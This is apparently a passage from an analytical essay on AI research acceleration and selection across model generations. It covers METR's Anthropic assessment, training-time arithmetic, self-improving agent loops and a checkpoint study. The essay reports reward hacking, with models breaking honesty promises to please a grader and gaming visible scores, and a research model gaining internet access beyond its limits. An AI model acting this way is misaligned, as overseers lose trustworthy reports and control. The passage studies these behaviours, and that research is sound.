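The best outside evidence about speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, the use of AI, and training compute (the computing power used to train models).

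Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

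When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life" there.

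Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. They have some reason to do so, because METR took no payment and Anthropic's private figures were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, the central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

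The 80 percent figure is less certain than the 1.9 figure. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. This budget is separate from the one for training the final model, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such an increase. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples the effective labour and experiment compute stays the same, progress is 2.1 times as fast. If experiment compute also quadruples, progress is 4 times as fast, and the extra compute accounts for nearly half of the speedup. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is counted.

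This dispute matters more for the forecast than for the present, since research went faster either way. A speed-up that needs both AI researchers and data centres will be harder to repeat than one that needs only the researchers, because a company can copy an AI researcher at will but not a data centre.

### A different picture at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was by then writing most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

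A few weeks later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. He was speaking in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November. The Arabic version (Morris, 2026) is headlined *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, which means "DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves".

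Both statements can be true if AI started to matter more during the autumn, or if Kavukcuoglu was using the phrase loosely to mean any help from AI. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements. It also shows that a high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic's share was above 80 percent in May and Google DeepMind's was more than half, but only one of the two companies found that its progress had sped up.

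### Twice the progress or twice the models

When METR published its assessment, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR measured the rise in benchmark scores per year, which is the number of models per year multiplied by the average improvement from one model to the next, so the doubling does not necessarily mean that Anthropic produced twice as many models.

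Suppose a company used to bring out two flagship models a year, each 5 points better than the last, and its scores now rise by 19 points a year instead of 10. It might be releasing almost four models a year with the same 5-point steps. Or it might still be releasing two, each 9.5 points better than the one before. Benchmark trends look much the same in both cases. Selection for coherence gets nearly twice as many rounds in the first case and no extra rounds at all in the second. (It might even weaken in the second, since a bigger redesign can erase more of what selection gained.)

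There is some evidence for bigger steps between models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Mythos Preview as a very large jump. It considers whether the jump occurred because the model belongs to a new tier, larger than the Opus models, and used more compute than the trend would predict. If so, progress might slow again with later models. A company that uses its gains to build a larger model gets a better model but not an additional generation.

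Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview doesn't account for all of the acceleration. He grants that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but the scores of unreleased models don't fit that pattern. Including Anthropic's latest internal releases raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This supports a lasting change in pace, but it doesn't show how many of those internal models had a new pretrained base.

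An earlier speed-up seems to have come mostly from post-training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines with a break between them fitted best, and models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as models that don't. At about the same time, developers had begun using much more reinforcement learning in post-training and letting models do more computing per answer. Neither change requires a new base model. The fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems that allow a model only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

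The timing of releases can also affect how fast progress appears in Epoch AI's analysis. If a lab releases small improvements as it makes them instead of saving them up, its best public score rises earlier, and progress can look faster when it isn't. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with straight lines drawn between releases, and its main conclusions still held.

### Where the months go

Between one flagship model and the next, researchers have to work out what to change, the company has to train and test the new model, and someone has to decide whether to keep it and build on it. Automated research mainly shortens the first step, so its effect on the total time depends on how long the other steps take.

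Companies don't publish how long each stage takes. For illustration, suppose research takes 5 months, training 3 and testing 1, with the decision made as soon as the tests are done. A generation then takes 9 months, which gives about 1.33 generations a year.

| Change to research | Research time (months) | Whole generation (months) | Generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 1.33 |
| Research twice as fast | 2.5 | 6.5 | 1.85 |
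| Researchers ten times as fast, experiment compute unchanged | 1.6 | 5.6 | 2.15 |
| Instant research | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Even if research took no time, training and testing would still take 4 months, so the company could produce at most three generations a year. This limit is lower if training takes up more of the total time. With 2 months of research, 6 of training and 1 of testing, instant research would only raise the rate from 1.33 to 1.71 generations a year.

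The row with researchers ten times as fast comes from an estimate of how much AI is helping at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's finding of doubled progress. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) The argument goes roughly like this:

- Capability grows through more training compute and through *compute multipliers*, ideas that get more out of the same compute. If training compute isn't growing any faster, then doubling overall progress requires ideas to arrive more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
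- Finding ideas takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
- The easy ideas go first. After several months of rapid progress, staying at the faster pace takes even more labour, perhaps 10 times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Other estimates are lower. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median was 4 times, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026) starts from the company's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, and calculates that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

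If the tenfold figure is accurate, it shortens the time between flagship models surprisingly little. By the same square-root rule, making researchers ten times as fast without giving them more compute for experiments makes research about 3.2 times as fast, and the number of generations rises by only about 60 percent.

### Overlapping work and shorter runs

The table assumes that a company finishes each stage before starting the next, but at large companies researchers work on the next model while the current one trains. If the stages overlapped fully, the time between models would equal the length of the longest stage. In the example that is 5 months, or 2.4 models a year. Faster research would raise the rate to 4 a year, and training would then be the longest stage.

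But when models come out closer together, each one doesn't necessarily influence the next throughout its development. In the example with full overlap, researchers spend nine months developing and testing model A. They start on model B after five months, so B's research is four-fifths done by the time A's test results are in. Model C is the first whose researchers can have A's help and test results from the start, and it comes out ten months after A. The company releases 2.4 models a year, but a full generation, meaning the time from a model to the first successor it can influence throughout, is slightly longer than it would be without any overlap.

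Cattle breeders count in the same way. They measure a generation by the age of the parents when a calf is born, so a farm that has calves every month doesn't have twelve generations a year. This measure is a little too strict for AI, because once A is finished it can still write training examples for B, grade B's answers during post-training and speed up the last of the coding. A is therefore in effect partly a parent of B, and the effective rate is somewhere between 1.2 and 2.4.

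Shorter training runs would help more. Forethought estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves about every six months, though this is very uncertain. If a company used all of that gain to shorten training, a 3-month run would take about three weeks after a year. If research were also twice as fast, the time between models would be 4.25 months, or 2.8 generations a year. AI agents are also good at some of the work of speeding up training. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Full-scale training code presumably has much less waste left to remove, because teams of engineers have been optimizing it for years.

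However, companies have mostly not used efficiency gains to save time. Forethought contrasts using them to make an equally good model more cheaply, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, with using them to make a better model, as it did with GPT-4. Developers get far more excited about the better model. As long as they do, training runs will stay long and the improvement from one model to the next will grow.

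However, faster research also gives companies a reason to shorten their training runs, even if nobody cares about the number of generations. A company that starts a run commits to the recipe it has that day. If recipes improve slowly, a six-month run loses little by this, but if they improve very quickly, the model will be out of date by the time it's finished, and the company would have done better to wait a month and train for a shorter time.

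The easiest way to save training time is to continue training an existing model, which lets a developer skip most of the 3 months. The work then follows the shorter cycles for checkpoints and post-trained releases instead of the flagship cycle.

### Forethought's feedback loop

So far, research has sped up once and stayed at the new speed. If better AI does better research, one speed-up could lead to another. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explores this with a toy model in which the number of chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research.

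Suppose the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Its first two papers, written over 2 months, double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need 3 months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

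If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, so in theory the software would improve infinitely within that time. In reality, physical limits would stop the improvement at some point.

The two cases differ in *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it's below 1. Epoch AI estimated *r* at 1.4 for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) cite a range of 0.5 to 2 for AI software in general, after allowing for limits on experiments. They put the chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration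 at about 50 percent, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They raise this to about 75 percent if AI also improves chip design, and to about 90 percent if robots build the chip factories too.

Software efficiency can double without a new generation of models. In the accelerating case, software efficiency in the toy model goes to infinity within 8 months, but a company that still needed 4 months to train and test each flagship could finish only two in that time. Forethought names two main obstacles, the fixed compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each generation, and concludes that both would slow progress without necessarily preventing the explosion. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so runs could get shorter as the loop speeds up.

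The time it takes to train a model matters more for selection than for capability. Suppose software efficiency starts to double every 5 days. A 3-month training run would span eighteen doublings, and a company that waited until the end to use them would get one very large jump in capability but only one round of selection between flagship models. To speed up selection, the company would have to use its better software to train more often, and the pace would depend on how short a useful run can be. Testing would also limit the pace, because even with much better software, a company couldn't find out in an afternoon whether a model sticks to its goals for a month.

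Davidson and colleagues define accelerating progress as each increment of capability, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, coming sooner than the last. Although their examples are flagship models, these increments don't necessarily correspond to model generations. The size of an increment is fixed in their definition, while companies choose how much improvement to put into each model.

### What people expect, and why some doubt it

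Some people close to the work expect full automation soon. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, according to an article on the investor site Futu. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check whether METR looked at training time.

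Doubters can point to a fair but difficult test in which AI had to come up with the idea itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to find something as good as a new training technique published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing it. They ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time, and their best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain.

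Anthropic's agents did far better on another research problem, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

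Together, the two experiments suggest that agents are much better at raising a given score than at finding new techniques. Anthropic argues that this needn't slow progress much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, automation could remove most of the research time between two similar models well before it can replace the researchers who invent new kinds of model. That would favour many small improvements over a few large ones.

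Another possible limit is human attention. Anthropic expects that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, their review will become the bottleneck. Deciding which model to keep could also become a bottleneck. It takes very little time now, but faster research doesn't shorten it unless people hand the decision to AI as well.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also deliberately lengthen the time between models. In June 2026, Anthropic was willing to slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tom's Hardware commented that this was obviously not going to happen. Less than six months later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run.

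Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei also proposed a law that would bar a much stronger model from helping to build the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

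OpenAI's pauses were shorter. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

In the worked example with research twice as fast, a generation takes 6.5 months. If each delay applied to every generation and simply added to the total, the rates would be:

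| Delay in each generation | Generations a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.85 |
| 14 days | 1.7 |
| Six weeks | 1.5 |
| 60 to 90 days | 1.4 to 1.3 |

So the wait that Amodei wants to make law would undo nearly all of the speed-up, returning the company to about its earlier rate of 1.33 generations a year. The other delays would leave part of the speed-up in place.

These are upper limits on the effect, because staff keep doing research with older models during a delay and use what they learn in the next run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response to Amodei's essay that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

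The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would probably affect selection more than capability, because it applies to a model's use in building the next one, which is what makes it a parent. A training delay may not delay that use, since a finished model can help with research while the company waits to start its next run.

Slower generations don't have to mean weaker selection for coherence, because the yearly gain is proportional to ρ/L and more informative tests can make up for longer generations. Suppose a company with no waiting period runs hurried tests (ρ = 0.05) and has 1.85 generations a year. If a law made it wait 60 to 90 days and it used the time to test models on long, realistic projects (ρ = 0.2), it would have about 1.3 or 1.4 generations a year and about three times the yearly gain in coherence. Whether a waiting period slows this kind of selection therefore depends on how the company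 uses the time.

### One, two or six flagship generations a year

Nobody has published how long each stage takes, which a proper estimate would need. The three cases below use rough guesses, in months, for a company near the frontier over the next year or two. They ignore overlap, which makes releases more frequent but doesn't shorten full generations much.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
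| Research | 4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Training | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Testing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Waiting | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **6.1** | **2** |
| **Generations a year** | **1** | **2** | **6** |

In the low case, AI helps only a little, the company uses its efficiency gains to build bigger models that take longer to train, and a 90-day wait becomes law. In the middle case, researchers work ten times as fast but don't have enough compute for experiments, training runs take as long as they do now, and Anthropic's 14-day wait applies. The high case requires research to become ten times as fast overall, so compute for experiments can't be much of a limit. It also requires the company to shorten its training runs with better algorithms, halve its testing, and have no waiting period.

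The middle case seems most likely. METR's evidence makes it hard to believe that AI has little effect at Anthropic, while the high case is hard to assume for the whole industry given Google DeepMind's October report. Six models a year could still be too low if the loop Forethought describes accelerates and useful training runs take only days.

With the values from the earlier worked case (the best of ten candidates, a weakly informative score and modest heritability), coherence would rise by 0.09 standard deviations a year with one generation a year, 0.18 with two and 0.55 with six. After a year at six generations, the average model would be at about the 71st percentile of the original candidates. That estimate is generous because hardly any company can afford to pretrain ten full-sized flagships and discard nine. With only two candidates per generation, six generations a year would raise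 coherence by just 0.2 standard deviations. The six-generation case also gets part of its speed from halving the tests, which would probably make the score less informative.

On these numbers, automated research could make selection among flagship models a few times stronger and still leave it fairly weak. Twelve or fifty generations a year would require systems such as checkpoints and scaffolds, which developers can revise without pretraining a new base model.

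## Selection among checkpoints, agents and scaffolds

The fastest way to get more generations is to change only the scaffold around the pretrained model, which an agent can edit in minutes and test within hours. Training an existing model further takes longer, but still far less time than building a new flagship model.

Several research groups have automated one or the other. One of their systems went through about a hundred candidates in eight days. A line of flagship models with two generations a year would take fifty years to reach a hundred. But only seven of the candidates were improvements worth building on, so the number of candidates is a poor measure of the number of generations.

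### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin version runs tests instead. It starts from one simple agent, which consists of a frozen language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. A round goes like this:

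1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. *Propose a change.* A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. *Make the change.* The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. *Test the child.* It tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets fifty more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
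5. *Keep or drop it.* Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score. About half of them manage this.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, up from 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements were sensible and fairly ordinary. One agent gained a tool that replaces a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and another began retrying if its solution had changed only the tests.

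Since every working child stays in the archive, selection happens in the choice of parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. A childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to be chosen. But once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two are nearly even. The rule favours successful agents and then deliberately spreads the offspring around.

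Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with other rules. The Polyglot scores here are for a smaller set of tasks, on which the first agent scored 14 percent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, with the rule above | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always build on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always build on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

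Building on the latest working agent regardless of its score is close to no selection, and it produced almost no improvement, so selection contributed to the gains. But always building on the best agent, the strictest form of selection, did worse than the softer rule. In the SWE-bench run, the line leading to the final agent twice passed through a child that scored below its parent, and the strict rule would have abandoned that line.

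A team that wants the most capable agent therefore has a reason to weaken selection, which would also slow the spread of coherence, because agents that waver stay in the archive and keep having children. (The comparison isn't quite even. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, and the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each.)

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent together with all its descendants. This could favour traits that help only after several generations and that a single agent's score would not reflect.

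A child agent inherits its parent's code, including the prompts, tools, working routines and any system for keeping notes. The model's weights don't change, and the child inherits what the parent worked out during a task only if the parent wrote it down.

A scaffold can be reused when a new flagship model replaces the one inside it, but the scaffold's traits may not carry over. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the SWE-bench scaffolds, it scored 19 percent with the original and 59.5 percent with the evolved one. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini barely helped the same Claude model, raising its score from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.

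### AIDE² and its seven improvements

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, applies the same idea to agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code, a way to score it and a fixed budget, and tries to improve the code. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. Each new version works through the same set of research tasks, and the system keeps it only if it beats the best version so far.

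The research agent gets one set of scores while it works, and the outer loop evaluates it on another set, computed from data the agent never sees. This makes cheating less useful. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best version on the visible scores but not on the hidden ones.

The system ran unattended for eight days and tried 99 rewrites. It kept seven, which raised the hidden grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites. The final agent pursues several kinds of approach and no longer puts all its effort into refining its best solution. It also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about fifty times shorter on two of the outside benchmarks.

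A result from Srikanth and colleagues bears directly on the claim that a trait can spread without anyone choosing it. They asked agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, then put the code into real training programs to see if the speed-up survived. The loop had never measured *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without doing the job that the score is supposed to measure. Yet the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent of cases for the original agent to 39 percent for the version from step 47 and 32 percent for the final version.

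The argument about coherence relies on side effects of this kind, though this one involves a different trait and a welcome change. The evidence is thin, because it comes from three agents in one lineage and the whole fall amounts to about nine cases out of 38. Nobody knows which rewrites caused it. The explanation may also be fairly direct, since solutions that only look good get lower hidden scores, and the final agent's prompts include an instruction to prefer solutions that generalise.

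Selection can also keep features that do nothing. The final agent has a rule to stop it from picking solutions that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs, it had never changed a choice. Presumably it survived because it was added with something useful.

Whether improved agents are also better at improving agents matters a lot for the pace. The main run doesn't test this, because Weco's human-engineered agent wrote all 99 rewrites. In a separate test, the agent from step 47 wrote the rewrites instead. Across three runs of 50 steps each, the average grade was 0.780, against 0.782 with the human-engineered agent. Srikanth and colleagues call this inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers better evidence, since it reached 50 percent when improved agents made the changes and 39 percent when the original agent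 made them all. This shows that improved agents produce better children in each round, but it doesn't show that they complete more rounds per week.

The two rewrites that the system kept after step 47 may also have helped less than the earlier ones. With them, scores rose clearly on only one of the four outside benchmarks and fell slightly on two.

### Models that train on their own exercises

Some loops also change the weights, without going back to pretraining. In R-Zero, one model invents problems and another tries to solve them. The loop keeps the problems that the solver gets right on only some attempts, which suggests they are about hard enough. Both models then train, and the next round starts from the updated versions. Agent0 works similarly, with a problem-writer that can use tools.

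Both loops select among problems but not among models, because each round starts from whatever model the previous round produced. There is therefore no selection between generations, however fast the rounds run.

*Selection Is Not Learning* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the updates were worth keeping. Of 96 updates from problems with verified answers in Skill Self-Play, a related loop, 60 did not make correct answers more likely. R-Zero and Agent0 went wrong earlier, when choosing problems. When the solver tried the chosen problems again, 42 percent of R-Zero's and 52 percent of Agent0's were not of the right difficulty.

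Better rules for choosing problems can't fully solve this. Yang and colleagues prove that two models can behave identically, yet the same update can improve one and make the other worse. Someone therefore has to test the updated model to find out whether it improved.

Their remedy, HeirCommit, freezes the updated model, compares it with the current one on fresh questions, and keeps the current one unless the update does better. Across the three loops, it accepted between 23 and 52 percent of updates. Of the updates that each loop would have inherited without HeirCommit, 47 to 77 percent were harmful, compared with 13 to 16 percent of those it accepted. Accepting the same number of updates at random didn't help.

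A second method, EvoHeir, separates two things that a model can pass on: its weights and its experience. Each round trains two branches from the current model and picks the best set of weights. That model then studies worked solutions from the other branch and from earlier rounds, concentrating on problems it got wrong. Finally, HeirCommit decides whether the result replaces the current model. Yang and colleagues ran this for ten rounds on four small open models. Averaged over the four, the scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

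| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 29.4 |
| R-Zero | 32.1 |
| Agent0 | 33.5 |
| EvoHeir without the shared solutions | 33.7 |
| EvoHeir | 35.1 |

EvoHeir is built on an R-Zero-style loop, so selection among branches and updates seems to have added about 1.6 points and the shared solutions about 1.5, on top of the 2.7 from ordinary training. As in Gilestro's experiment with three lineages, learning contributed more than selection, though here selection's contribution was sizable.

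A rejected model can still influence its rivals' successors through the archive of solutions. Solutions from rounds in which HeirCommit rejected the model added 0.66 percentage points beyond what solutions from the accepted rounds gave. If a developer discards an incoherent model but trains the next one on its work, some of the incoherence may come back.

### Generations that add nothing

*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) provides the strongest negative evidence. It tests whether evolution with language models beats asking the model many times. The task was to find the formula behind a set of data points. In the evolutionary version, the model received earlier successful formulas and wrote new ones based on them. In the control, it wrote every formula from scratch. Each method got 100 calls to the model per attempt, and there were 75 attempts.

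The two versions did about equally well. The median error on data outside the original range was 0.045 with parents and 0.049 without, and each solved 16 of the 75. When Li told the model to combine the best parts of several parents, the error rose to 0.200 and it solved only 11. The quality of the first proposals predicted almost perfectly which attempts would succeed.

Li then collected the terms from all the independent proposals and used an ordinary search program to find the best combination. This solved 50 of the 75 in one generation. Four more generations of the most careful version barely changed the count, which went to 47, 51, 51 and 51. On another set of 90 attempts, the count started at 23 and then went to 22, 23, 21 and 22. With a cruder version, the count fell from 50 to 38.

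In the breeder's equation, the problem corresponds to low heritability. Useful terms carried over only weakly from one formula to the next, so little improvement accumulated despite variation and selection.

One plausible reason the Darwin Gödel Machine does so much better is how its agents reproduce. A child agent starts as a copy of its parent's code with one change, whereas the model writes a child formula from scratch, with the parent shown only as an example. Li's second test, on writing programs that pack items into bins, fits this explanation. On the harder cases, the gains came from information that the system stored outside the model, not from the number of generations.

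But neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor AIDE² was tested against Li's control, which would mean comparing the evolved agent with the best of, say, 99 independent rewrites of the original. Until someone does this, it's hard to say how much of their progress came from building on earlier improvements and how much from having many tries.

So not every round of a loop is an effective generation for coherence. R-Zero's rounds pass on weights without any choice between models. Little carries over between Li's rounds, although they do involve choice. In AIDE², 92 of the 99 rewrites left no descendants, and some of the other seven may have changed nothing that affects coherence.

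Even so, selection could be fast. Seven kept rewrites in eight days is about 320 a year. The least productive run kept two, or about 90 a year if it also took eight days. Each of the seven was, on average, the best of about fourteen candidates. With the values from the earlier worked case (ρ = 0.2 and h² = 0.3), coherence would rise by about 0.7 standard deviations in eight days, four times the gain from two flagship generations in a year.

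That comparison overstates the gains from selecting among scaffolds, because rewrites of one scaffold around one frozen model probably differ much less in coherence than separately trained models do. If their standard deviation is a tenth as large, the eight days produce a gain of only 0.07 of a flagship standard deviation. Nobody knows whether a loop could keep up its early pace for a year.

### Checkpoints of a single run

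Traits can also change a great deal without a new model generation. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints from one such run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. It examined whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader would reward, which is hard to tell when the grader rewards what the developers intended.

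Their method was to make the two disagree:

- They took a checkpoint and made two copies.
- They trained one copy on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents had it the other way round.
- They gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

A larger difference between the copies means that the model's behavior depends more on what it believes the grader rewards. With an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewards task completion broke its promise 40 percent of the time, and the other copy did so 24 percent of the time. With a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later checkpoints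 also followed the grader's preferences more on average, though the trend varied between evaluations.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

A trait can spread in training even if the grader doesn't score it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation within a training run, where the "parents" are the possible answers to a prompt and reward makes some of them more common. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, a trait that the reward did not measure became more common when it was positively correlated with what the reward did measure, and rarer when the correlation was negative.

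Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, concerns one such pressure, the variety of training tasks. It led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking could prevail even if it was very rare at the start, as long as training was varied enough.

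In a training run with a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced about one time in a hundred, while a strategy that works on all of them is reinforced constantly. Steady pursuit of a goal might be such a strategy, but so is working out what each grader rewards. A model that does the latter could seem to have a different goal in every task, though it could also be described as having a single, very stable preference for approval. More varied training could therefore make a model's visible choices either more or less coherent.

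All of this is within-training selection. In the o3 run, each checkpoint continued into the next, so saving a thousand checkpoints instead of ten wouldn't have added any generations.

Branching changes that, because a developer who starts three training runs from one checkpoint, compares the results and continues from the best has carried out a round of between-generation selection. Going back to an earlier checkpoint because a later one behaved badly is also a round of selection between generations. EvoHeir can work this way too, since its candidates can include checkpoints from partway through a branch. A developer with automated tests could select this way every few days, and each child would begin with an exact copy of its parent's weights.

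If coherence rises steadily along one unbranched training run, longer training is enough to explain the rise, and faster generations did not contribute to it.

### What testing costs

Testing a new version costs far more than proposing one. Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 per agent to test it on sixty SWE-bench tasks. About 41 of their 80 new agents reached this test, which therefore accounted for more than $14,000 of the run's $22,000 cost. Srikanth and colleagues also found testing far more expensive than proposing, so they used an expensive model to write the rewrites and a cheap one to run the candidates.

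Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured these costs directly. They gave agents a sequence of programming tasks and counted tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. They separated the tokens spent on the tasks from those spent on improving the agent. Three of the loops they tested try out new versions of an agent before adopting them:

| Loop | Testing, as a share of the cost of improvement | Share of that cost spent on things no later task used |
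|---|---|---|
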